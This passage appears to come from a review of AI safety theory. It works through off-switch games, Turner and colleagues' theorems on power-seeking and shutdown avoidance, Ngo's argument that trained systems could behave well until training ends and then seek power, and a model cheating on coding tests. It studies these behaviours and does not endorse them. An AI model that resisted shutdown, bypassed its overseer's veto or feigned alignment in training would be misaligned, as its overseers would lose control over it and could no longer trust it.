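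Letting the human order a shutdown partway through the plan doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing. Its mistake is in the formula that contains θ, which it treats as certain even though it is uncertain about θ itself, as the theory recommends.

A wrong prior can also make a robot stop deferring. Suppose one in ten actions of some type is bad, with the usual payoffs of +10 for a good action and −20 for a bad one, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. If she orders a robot with the correct prior to stop, it raises its estimate that the action is bad to 68 per cent and obeys. A robot that thinks only one such action in a thousand is bad raises its estimate to about 2 per cent. It still expects to gain about 9.4 by carrying on, so it concludes that she has made a mistake and disobeys.

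Carey considered several repairs to his example. If the designers hard-code the robot to stop when told to, the human can get 0.9 on average, with 1 from working robots and 0 from faulty ones. But if a faulty robot can bypass the part of the plan where the shutdown order works, it will, and the large losses return. A big reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding it.

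Carey argued that designers can't make the robot uncertain about everything that might be wrong, including its formula and its prior, because no one can compute with uncertainty about all possible worlds and values. He expected real systems to rely on approximations, which may contain mistakes of their own. He recommended a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. The robot should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module, even when much of the robot's other code is wrong. He thought such a system was feasible within the assistance-game framework, but he didn't describe one.

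### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The human in the original game knows exactly how good the action is. In practice, a robot may know much more than its overseer about its next action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each player private information but kept the other favourable assumptions, including a perfectly rational human and a robot that shares her payoff.

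In one of their games, a human asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has some code and knows whether it is legacy (written for version 1.0) or modern (written for version 2.0), but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

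| Human's computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she can't infer from its question which code it has. With version 1.0, she expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses. With version 2.0, she expects 2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average. When the assistant asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. Modern code is then worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

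The assistant avoids the human's veto because she would use it at the wrong time. If the assistant always asked when it had legacy code, she would refuse only on version 1.0, where that code is worth 3.

Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without reducing the payoff. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to wait. But telling the human more can make the assistant wait less often, as they found in a game with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

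| Human's computer | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A at once and wait only with code B. She then knows that the assistant has code B whenever it waits, and she refuses only on version 1.0. The pair avoids the loss of 5 and runs the code in every other case. The average payoff is 8/6, or about 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the assistant always waited. Garber and colleagues also found a game in which giving the assistant less information makes it wait less often.

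Letting the two talk can solve the problem. In the file-deletion game, if the assistant tells her which code it has and then always waits, the average payoff is 2, the highest possible. They can also reach 2 if she tells the assistant which version she has and it decides alone. More generally, an assistant that can report everything it knows can always wait without lowering the average payoff. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can make it go from always waiting to almost never waiting.

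These solutions require the human to draw the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues also considered a human who ignores the fact that she was asked. Giving such a human more information can reduce the payoff, so an assistant that could choose what she sees might have a reason to keep her less informed.

The assistant avoids the switch only when doing so benefits the human, but Garber and colleagues still worry because the payoff in the game may not include everything she cares about. In that case, the best policy for that payoff may be bad for her. They leave open how often such games arise in practice. Nayebi avoids the problem by rewarding deference separately and above everything else, so the assistant waits regardless of what each side knows.

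### Agents that don't value information

Neth questions the comparison between deferring and gathering free information. Good's theorem about free information assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalise, meaning that it will revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it gets new evidence. Neth thinks advanced AI systems may not satisfy either assumption.

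Designers might want a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of such agents, who sometimes avoid free evidence because it might mislead them. Real systems will also at best approximate conditionalising, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. An advanced system would know that it is a physical object whose updating can go wrong, and Neth has shown elsewhere that any chance of failing to conditionalise can make it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

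These points matter little in the original game with a rational human. Waiting is never worse there, whatever U is, so even a very cautious robot has no reason to avoid it. The robot doesn't have to update anything either, because the human makes the decision.

The robot's attitude to risk matters more when the human makes mistakes. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20, and she misjudges it 20 per cent of the time. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 2, so a robot that maximises expected value waits. One cautious rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. It values waiting at −20 + 0.9² × 20 + 0.4² × 10 = −2.2, so a robot that follows it switches itself off, which is worth 0. That makes the robot less useful, but it doesn't take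 control away from the human.

When a robot asks for advice and then decides for itself, it matters whether it updates correctly on the answer. Misreading a rational human's answer does the same damage as a human error. If the robot's proposed action has a 0.9 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.1 chance of being worth −20, asking is worthwhile unless the robot misreads more than about 18 per cent of answers. A small chance of error would deter only a robot that had little to gain from asking.

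### Misleading answers

Neth's other argument applies even if the robot satisfies all of Good's assumptions. Rob, the digital assistant, now thinks the hotel booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If she always answers truthfully, asking her and doing as she says is worth 40.5. But if the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking.

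Suppose the chance is 2 per cent. If Rob hears a no, there is still about a 16 per cent chance that Alice would like the hotel. The booking would be worth 45 on average if she did and −5 if she didn't, so Rob expects it to be worth about 2.8 and books anyway. Good's theorem is still true, because hearing an answer could never make Rob's own decision worse if asking has no drawbacks, but the theorem doesn't give Rob a reason to obey the answer.

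Some misleading answers come from noise, such as a bad microphone, and designers can reduce that. If Rob asks twice and the errors are independent, two refusals lower the chance that Alice would like the hotel to below 0.4 per cent, and Rob doesn't book. But Neth points out that people also lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves, and asking again won't correct that. Designers could try to make a system ignore this possibility, but it would then perform badly at tasks that require understanding people. Neth's example is the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another.

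### The cost of asking and other sources of information

The off-switch game also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. A robot with a 0.9 chance of +10 would accept a delay that reduced the payoff by 1 to get a rational human's decision, but a robot that is 99.9 per cent sure of +10 would bypass her to avoid a delay that reduced it by only 0.03.

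The robot may have other ways to get information, such as a test it could run after disabling its off switch. This gives the robot a reason to bypass the human only if she is unreliable or slow to answer, because no test can do better than a rational human who decides without delay.

A robot's incentive to stop deferring can also grow over time. The robot that learned its owner's preferences obeyed less as it learned, because it gained less information from each new order. Some safety researchers call the general form of this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned all it can from people, their decisions can no longer reduce its uncertainty, so it no longer has this reason to defer to them.

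### More robots and more people

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended the game to two robots, each of which can take action A, take action B or ask the human to choose. They call the system corrigible if both robots ask the human in its only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither robot would gain by changing its strategy alone.

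In one example, two industrial robots should take different resources, but neither knows which one it should take. The table shows their shared payoffs in each of the two possible situations.

| First robot, second robot | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | 3 |
| A, B | 4 | 1 |
| B, A | 1 | 4 |
| B, B | 2 | 2 |

If the situations are equally likely and neither robot asks, the best they can do is both choose A, for a payoff of 3. If both ask, they get 4 when the human chooses correctly. In the model, a human who errs picks the worst outcome, which is worth 1. If she chooses correctly with probability *p*, asking is worth 1 + 3*p* on average, which exceeds 3 when *p* is above two thirds. Asking is then the best choice for each robot whatever the other one does.

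The result is less consistent when the robots might have conflicting interests, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each player's best move depends on the other's. Dable-Heath and colleagues found cases in which a robot becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational, so designers of such a system can't assume that robots will defer more to a more rational overseer.

Researchers have done less work on games with several humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second human to future research, but a small example shows why it could matter. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to Ann's and Ben's interests, and only Ann can reach the switch. An action is certainly worth 10 to Ben and is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to Ann. If Ann presses the switch considering only her own interests, the robot learns that the action is worth −2 to her. The total is still 8, so the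 robot would rather bypass her, even though she is rational and knows exactly what she wants.

### Which failures engineering could remove

Better engineering can reduce many of these failures. Designers can make questions quicker and easier to answer, have the robot explain what it knows before it asks, and include in its model more of the things people might care about. Careful verification can catch some sign errors, though Carey argued that an off switch should still work when verification has missed one.

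A robot also loses its reason to defer once it thinks the human is more likely to be wrong than the robot is. Better engineering may make this more common, since a robot that learns faster and predicts people more accurately gains less from asking them.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether treating a shutdown order as evidence about what people want is a strength or a flaw in these robots. It cites Milli and colleagues for the first view and Carey for the second. If the robot's model is right, disobeying a mistaken order helps the human. But a robot with a sign error reasons the same way, just as confidently, and the human needs the switch most when she can't tell which robot she has.

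Designers can avoid relying on the robot's judgement by rewarding deference for its own sake, as Nayebi does. The robot then also obeys mistaken orders, and Thorstad calls this kind of lost performance a safety tax. With the overcautious human who blocks a quarter of good actions, the tax is small, because waiting is worth 6.75 and acting 7. In the file-deletion game without messages, always waiting reduces the average payoff from 1.75 to 1.

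## Measuring power and counting reward functions: the theorems on optimal policies

The off-switch game is a model of when a robot will defer to a human whose wishes it is trying to satisfy. Other theorists left the human out and asked what agents with very different goals would have in common if they all acted optimally in the same environment.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved an early theorem about when agents take resources. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent spends resources to act in each region, some actions yield new resources, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it puts on the regions' final states. They proved that if the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, can extract more resources there than it uses up, and could do better elsewhere with the surplus, then every optimal strategy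 takes resources from that region. An agent that cares slightly about the region may also take them. For example, if the best result elsewhere is worth 10 without the region's resources and 13 with them, an agent that could lose at most 2 by disturbing the region still takes them.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy example, the agent wants as many bits as possible to equal 1. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If it gives no weight to one region, it burns all of that region's bits except perhaps one, provided the other regions start with enough zeros. They concluded that a powerful agent with no concern for people would trade with them only while trade yielded more than force. They didn't consider the theorems mathematically difficult. Their model requires the modeller to decide what counts as a resource, and it assumes that the agent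 knows the consequences of everything it does.

Turner and colleagues remove resources from the model. They begin with an MDP that has no reward function and ask how optimal policies behave as the reward function varies. Money or energy matters in this model only if having it changes which states the agent can reach.

### A formula for power

Some philosophers define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a reward function R can stand for a goal, and the optimal value V\*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward an agent can expect under R if it starts in state s. Turner and colleagues average this value over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

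POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which the modeller has to choose. Each part of the formula has a reason:

- V\* measures how well the agent could do at one goal, and averaging it over reward functions measures how well it could do at goals in general.
- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence.
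- Dividing by γ makes up for the fact that the rewards the agent can influence start one step later.
- Multiplying by 1 − γ turns a total into an average per step. Without this factor, POWER would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1, because a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

POWER is therefore the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onwards, averaged over goals.

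The four-state robot from the introduction to MDPs illustrates this. From Start it can go to Desk or to Off. It can stay in Desk or Kitchen or move between them, and it can never leave Off. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

In Off, the robot gets R(Off) on every later step. The discounted total of those rewards is γR(Off)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(Off). The average of R(Off) is 1/2, so Off has a POWER of 1/2.

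In Desk, the best plan is to settle in whichever of Desk and Kitchen has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so Desk has a POWER of 2/3. In general, the largest of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so each extra lasting option adds less than the one before.

The discount rate made no difference in those two cases, but it does at Start. If γ is near 1, where the robot ends up matters most, and it has three options, so POWER is 3/4. If γ is near 0, only the next step matters, and the robot can choose only between Desk and Off, so POWER is 2/3.

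An option adds less to POWER if the robot can't keep it. If the robot could visit Kitchen but always had to go straight back to Desk, then at γ = 0.9 the POWER of Desk would fall from 0.67 to about 0.59, because the robot could collect a high reward at Kitchen only every other step.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This definition only compares actions, so going to Desk seeks more POWER than going to Off, but neither action is power-seeking by itself. Turner and colleagues also proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A far-sighted agent therefore gains or loses little POWER through a move it can immediately undo.

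The formula assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER based on the policies an agent knows.

In their example, going left leads to two end states that are easy to reach. Going right leads to one that is easy to reach and two that each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that hasn't discovered the two rare actions has 2/3 on the left but 1/2 on the right. The theorems use POWER as defined for optimal agents.

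### Empowerment and power over people

An earlier measure with a similar name, information-theoretic empowerment, is the maximum information that an agent's actions can convey about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic environment, this is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about in n steps.

Empowerment can depend heavily on n, the number of steps considered. Suppose a robot has to walk back and forth between a hallway and any of three rooms, and can't stand still. Starting in the hallway, it can be in any of three places after an odd number of steps but only one after an even number, so its empowerment is about 1.6 bits for odd n and 0 for even n, however large n gets. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, its POWER in the hallway instead approaches 0.625 as γ approaches 1. This is the average of the hallway's expected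 reward, 1/2, and the expected reward of the best room, 3/4.

Empowerment can also fail to reflect whether choices are independent. For example, one restaurant might offer two set menus, while another lets diners combine either main course with either dessert. Both offer two possible main courses and two possible desserts, so empowerment is the same at each stage. But a diner who likes the main course from one menu and the dessert from the other can have both only at the second restaurant. POWER reflects this difference because it is based on the total reward the diner can obtain.

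Neither measures power over other people. An MDP represents other people only as part of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A robot alone on an island can have a lot of POWER, and a robot can gain POWER without taking any from someone else. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand formally when POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. They cite research on games in which an agent acts as an adversary if it minimises a human player's empowerment and helps the player if it maximises it.

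### Counting rearrangements of reward

The figures for the four-state robot depend on the uniform distribution. If the modeller is certain that the robot gets a reward of 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere, Off has a POWER of 1 and Desk has a POWER of 0. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks the claim may have limited predictive value.

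Early versions of the 2021 paper dealt with this dependence by assuming that every state's reward came independently from the same distribution. The published version instead compares each reward function with those in its orbit, the set of all reward functions obtained by rearranging its rewards among the states.

Suppose the four-state robot maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters. Off, Desk and Kitchen have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

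| Off | Desk | Kitchen | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Desk |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Kitchen |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Desk |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |

Shutdown is best in 2 of the 6 arrangements. Including Start's reward would give 24 arrangements, but shutdown would still be best in a third of them because the robot spends only one step in Start. If the robot could choose from nine living end states besides shutdown, and all ten had different rewards, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the arrangements.

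Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy its reverse. In symbols, f ≥most g means that for every R,

number of R′ in the orbit of R with f(R′) > g(R′) ≥ number with f(R′) < g(R′)

Ties between shutdown and staying on don't count for either side. One example is the earlier version of the robot that lost a point on every step in Desk or Kitchen and got 0 in Start and Off. The orbit of its reward function has six members, one for each way of assigning two 0s and two −1s to the four states. Judged by average reward, shutdown is strictly better in one of them (the original), staying on is strictly better in three, and the other two are ties. The original reward function is therefore in the minority of its orbit.

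The definition also covers a modeller who doesn't know the reward function. A probability distribution over reward functions has an orbit, formed by applying the same swaps to every reward function in the distribution. Swaps leave the uniform distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and "most" becomes an ordinary inequality. With uniform rewards on the table's three end states, shutdown is best with probability 1/3.

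These definitions give every arrangement equal weight, no matter how likely a designer would be to choose it. They do not establish whether such a count predicts anything about real systems.

### More options at any discount rate

Turner and colleagues represent each policy as a list of the discounted time the agent spends in each state. At γ = 0.9, a robot that goes from Start to Off and stays there spends 1 discounted step in Start and 9 in Off. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted steps times its reward. F(s) is the set of these lists for all policies starting in s.

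Some lists are never the only best one, whatever the rewards. For example, at least one of staying in Desk and moving to Kitchen for good is always at least as good as alternating between the two. F_nd(s), where "nd" means "non-dominated", leaves these lists out.

Set A contains a copy of set B if swapping certain pairs of states turns every list in B into a list in A. Swapping Off and Desk turns the list for staying in Off forever into the list for staying in Desk forever, which is one of the robot's options in Desk. Desk therefore contains a copy of everything the robot can do in Off.

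Proposition 6.6 concerns the POWER of two states, s and s′. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1,

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse statement is false for γ strictly between 0 and 1. Desk has such an option, moving to Kitchen, so it has more POWER than Off in this sense.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that a is optimal there. For a single known reward function, this is either 1 or 0. Suppose the lists available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. Then:

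- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, action a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most distributions of rewards.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a and a′ only by taking those actions (or equivalent ones) in s, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

Both conditions hold for the robot in Start, with Desk as a and Off as a′. So at every discount rate, going to Desk is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as going to Off is.

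"At least as many" can mean exactly half. At γ = 0.4, with rewards of 1 in Desk, 2 in Off and 3 in Kitchen, the robot does better by shutting down, because the reward in Kitchen comes too late to make up for a step in Desk. Staying on is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 per step, compared with 2 for shutdown. The best choices in the other five arrangements don't change, so shutdown is now optimal in 3 of the 6.

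Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot that has to cross a room containing a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would leave the robot with strictly fewer options, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to do so.

### The swapping argument

The proofs pair each reward function that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger set. For the four-state robot, let Von(R) be the best value it can get by going to Desk under reward function R, and Voff(R) the value of going to Off. Suppose R favours shutdown, and let R′ be R with the rewards of Off and Desk exchanged.

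1. Under R′, the robot can stay in Desk and get what it would have got in Off under R. So Von(R′) ≥ Voff(R).
2. R favours shutdown, so Voff(R) > Von(R).
3. Under R, the robot can stay in Desk and get what it would get in Off under R′. So Von(R) ≥ Voff(R′).
4. Putting these together, Von(R′) > Voff(R′), so R′ favours staying on.

Repeating the exchange restores R, so no two reward functions have the same partner. Therefore, at least as many members of the orbit favour staying on as favour shutdown.

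In the table, the arrangement 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2, and 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1. This pairs each arrangement in which Off is best with one in which Desk is best. The two in which Kitchen is best are left unpaired, so the count is four to two.

If there are nine end states in which the agent stays on, the reward for Off can be swapped with the reward for any of them. Each arrangement of rewards that favours shutdown then yields nine that favour staying on, which gives the ratio of nine to one. Turner and colleagues suspected that more complex environments create stronger incentives of this kind, but they left open whether a million suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than the single swap their 2021 theorems require.

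The imbalance comes entirely from the structure of the environment, because the agent can reach more states by staying on than by shutting down. This is the paper's answer to critics who say that concerns about power-seeking project human drives onto AI.

### Shutdown and average reward

Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 require a copy to match the time spent in every state, including states the agent only passes through. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy. The requirement is weaker for average-optimal policies, which maximise average reward over an unlimited future, because states the agent only passes through don't affect that average.

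RSD(s), the set of recurrent state distributions, contains the ways an agent starting in s can divide its time between states in the long run. The robot in Start has four: all its time in Off, all in Desk, all in Kitchen, or half in Desk and half in Kitchen.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns, D and D′. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that no pattern in either set shares a state with any non-dominated pattern outside them. Then

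P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average)

where P(D, average) is the probability that some pattern in D is average-optimal. If D also has a non-dominated pattern outside the copy, the reverse statement is false.

Suppose a robot has to choose between two one-way doors. The left door leads to one room and the right door leads to two. All three rooms have the same layout, and each has ten places where the robot can stop. Swapping the left room with one of the right-hand rooms shows that going right tends to be average-optimal. If all thirty places have different rewards and the robot ends up in the best one, it goes left in a third of the possible arrangements of those rewards. Proposition 6.12 shows that going right also tends to give the robot more POWER at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues think that forks like this are reasonably common in environments where some actions are irreversible.

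Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can also be sure of reaching another such state, then

P(RSD(s) without x, average) ≥most P(x, average)

If it has at least two alternatives, the reverse statement is false. The corollary follows from swapping x with one of the alternatives and applying Theorem 6.13.

This means only that agents tend not to stay in x, so a robot may still cross the centre of a room on its way somewhere else. But an agent can never leave a terminal state, so it can end up elsewhere only if it doesn't enter that state. Modellers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such models average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

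Their main illustration is the video game Pac-Man. They keep the rules for how the player and the ghosts move but drop the score, so a reward function can assign any number to any configuration of the game. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final configuration. In the position they discuss, going left means immediate death, while the other directions let the player reach thousands of long-run patterns that are unreachable by going left. The corollary therefore implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions in the count look nothing like the game's score.

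Each final configuration is a separate terminal state, so dying later in a different position counts as an alternative to dying now. Most reward functions therefore don't favour this particular death, which is a weaker claim than saying they favour staying alive indefinitely.

How a modeller divides up the states also affects how often shutdown is best. If the four-state robot had three distinguishable off states alongside Desk and Kitchen, and all five end states had different rewards, an off state would be best in three fifths of the arrangements.

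### Limits the authors state

The theorems apply to optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a broader property called retargetability.

The symmetries also have to be exact. Suppose the four-state robot could no longer stay in Desk. Swapping Off with Desk would then turn shutdown into staying in Desk, which the robot can't do. Suppose also that Start's reward is fixed, the other states have rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 in some order, and γ is 0.6. The robot shuts down whenever Off has a reward of 1. It also shuts down when Off has 0.9, because staying on then gives at most about 0.63 per step. So shutdown is optimal in 4 of the 6 arrangements, even though staying on still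 gives the robot access to more states.

Randomness can also break a symmetry. If two rooms are identical except that a robot slips, on average, once every hundred steps in one of them, no swap exactly matches the time it spends in one room with the time it spends in the other. Turner and colleagues hoped that later work would handle sets of options that are only approximately similar.

The general result about shutdown is for average reward, which delays don't affect. Suppose a robot can shut down now for a reward of 0.5 per step, or spend 100 steps with no reward on the way to a place worth 1 per step. A robot that maximizes average reward makes the journey. At γ = 0.99, the delay multiplies the value of the journey by about 0.37, so shutting down is better. Turner and colleagues proved that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does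 so when γ is close enough to 1. They left the corresponding question, about which actions are optimal, to future work.

An action that leads to more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. In one example, with uniform rewards and in the limit as γ approaches 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3.

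One layout that gives these numbers has a lobby to the north and a workshop to the north-east. The robot can stay in the lobby or go on to the workshop, and from the workshop it can go to either of two other places and stay there. The lobby has more POWER because the robot can reach all three of these final places from it. But unless the lobby is the best of the three, going there first only delays the robot. POWER depends on how good the robot's best outcome is on average, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how often that action is the best choice.

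The theorems don't include resources, so they don't show that optimal agents gather them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had proved a result about taking resources, but only by building resources into their model. Turner and colleagues also write that their results suggest average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. This claim is about a hypothetical real-world agent, and they say explicitly that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

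## From optimal policies to trained agents

The 2021 theorems describe agents that act optimally for a given reward function. No large trained system does this, because training covers only a small part of what a system could encounter and produces whatever policy the updates lead to. Developers use a reward function to adjust a system during training, but the system need not adopt that function as its goal.

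### Ngo's objection

The safety researcher Richard Ngo told Turner, in an online exchange, that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. He gave the example of a human optimal for reproduction, who would probably be born knowing an enormous amount and so wouldn't help predict what real people do. Ngo also argued that finding the optimal policy for anything like the real world would take infinite computation. He compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which gives the right answers without any skill at working them out. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, would not take over the world.

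Turner replied that theorists should solve a simplified problem first, then ask which differences from reality matter. He thought studying optimal behaviour could also show what a capable agent would not do. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals give an agent something better to do than shut down, a smarter agent can presumably see it too.

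Ngo answered that an agent acts on the goals it acquired in training, which may be very different from a random sample of reward functions. Perhaps gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps, easily produces agents that follow rules but rarely ones that plan. The rule-following agents could do well on almost any task without developing instrumental goals.

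Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that failing to listen to him was "a serious error" that had made Turner's work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems offered some interesting insight into the goals an agent represents internally and plans with.

Ngo objected to the method more than to the conclusion. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), he argued that learned goals could lead to power-seeking. Training would reinforce some misaligned goals, because a system that has them and expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour would behave well and earn high reward. It would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over.

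### Whether reward becomes the goal

In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that trained agents do not generally try to obtain reward. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, in which reward determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces whatever produced the agent's recent actions. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no obvious reason to press it, and doing so might even train the robot to stop cleaning.

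Proofs that some learning algorithms eventually reach an optimal policy assume very thorough exploration. Under that assumption, if the most rewarding thing in the world were a drug on another continent, the agent would eventually travel there. But if a real agent never tries the drug, it doesn't receive the reward that would reinforce taking it.

According to the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. He points out that a network trained by a policy-gradient method may itself contain a learning algorithm that plans how to get reward, so the training method doesn't determine what the network pursues.

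Turner has since conceded that in 2022 he overlooked that language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen any tendency they have to seek it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He doesn't consider it a counterexample when a model cheats on a programming test by copying the expected answers into its code, because the model may not be seeking the reward signal itself.

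Whoever is right, the theorems can't simply assume that an agent's goal is the reward function used to train it. One later paper treats the reward function as a setting of the training process, and another assumes that the agent learns some goal that fits its behaviour in training.

### Retargetable decisions

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if rearranging θ can make it favour B instead of A. It is *n*-retargetable if, in every orbit, there are *n* rearrangements that meet three conditions:

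- Each of them turns every θ that favours A into one that favours B.
- The results are all parameters that the modeller allows.
- No two results are the same, even if they come from different parameters.

It follows that in every orbit

number of parameters favouring B ≥ *n* × number favouring A

This extends the swapping argument from the 2021 paper. If *k* members of an orbit favour A, the *n* rearrangements turn them into *nk* different members that favour B. A larger number of suitable swaps therefore guarantees a stronger tendency. The 2021 paper had left open whether this was true.

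In the paper's small example, a game of Pac-Man can end with the player caught by a ghost, holding a cherry or holding an apple. These outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser picks the best outcome. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes that meet a threshold, here a utility of at least 3. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(utility), like the simulated human in Fisac's kitchen. The table shows how likely each agent is to end up with a fruit.

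| Utility of being caught | Number of arrangements | Maximiser | Satisficer | Boltzmann-rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

The maximiser and the Boltzmann-rational agent favour a fruit in four arrangements and the ghost in two. When they favour the ghost, swapping its utility with that of either fruit reverses the preference. There are two such swaps, so *n* is 2.

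The satisficer strictly favours a fruit in two of the six arrangements and is evenly split in the other four. It meets the condition because it never favours the ghost, and ties don't count. Its share of a third is lower than the two thirds that Turner and Tadepalli report for every agent in their example. With a threshold of 7, it would accept only the outcome worth 10 and behave exactly like the maximiser.

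These agents all choose based only on each outcome's utility. Turner and Tadepalli proved that any such procedure has the same tendency, provided that B contains *n* copies of A. The proof even covers an agent that minimises utility, which also gets a fruit in four of the six arrangements. An agent that always chose the ghost, whatever the utilities, would not be retargetable.

The result assumes that the agent can bring about the outcome it picks. For example, a player who presses buttons at random soon gets caught, even though an outcome chosen at random is usually a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to turning a steering wheel at random instead of driving to a random destination.

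### Montezuma's Revenge

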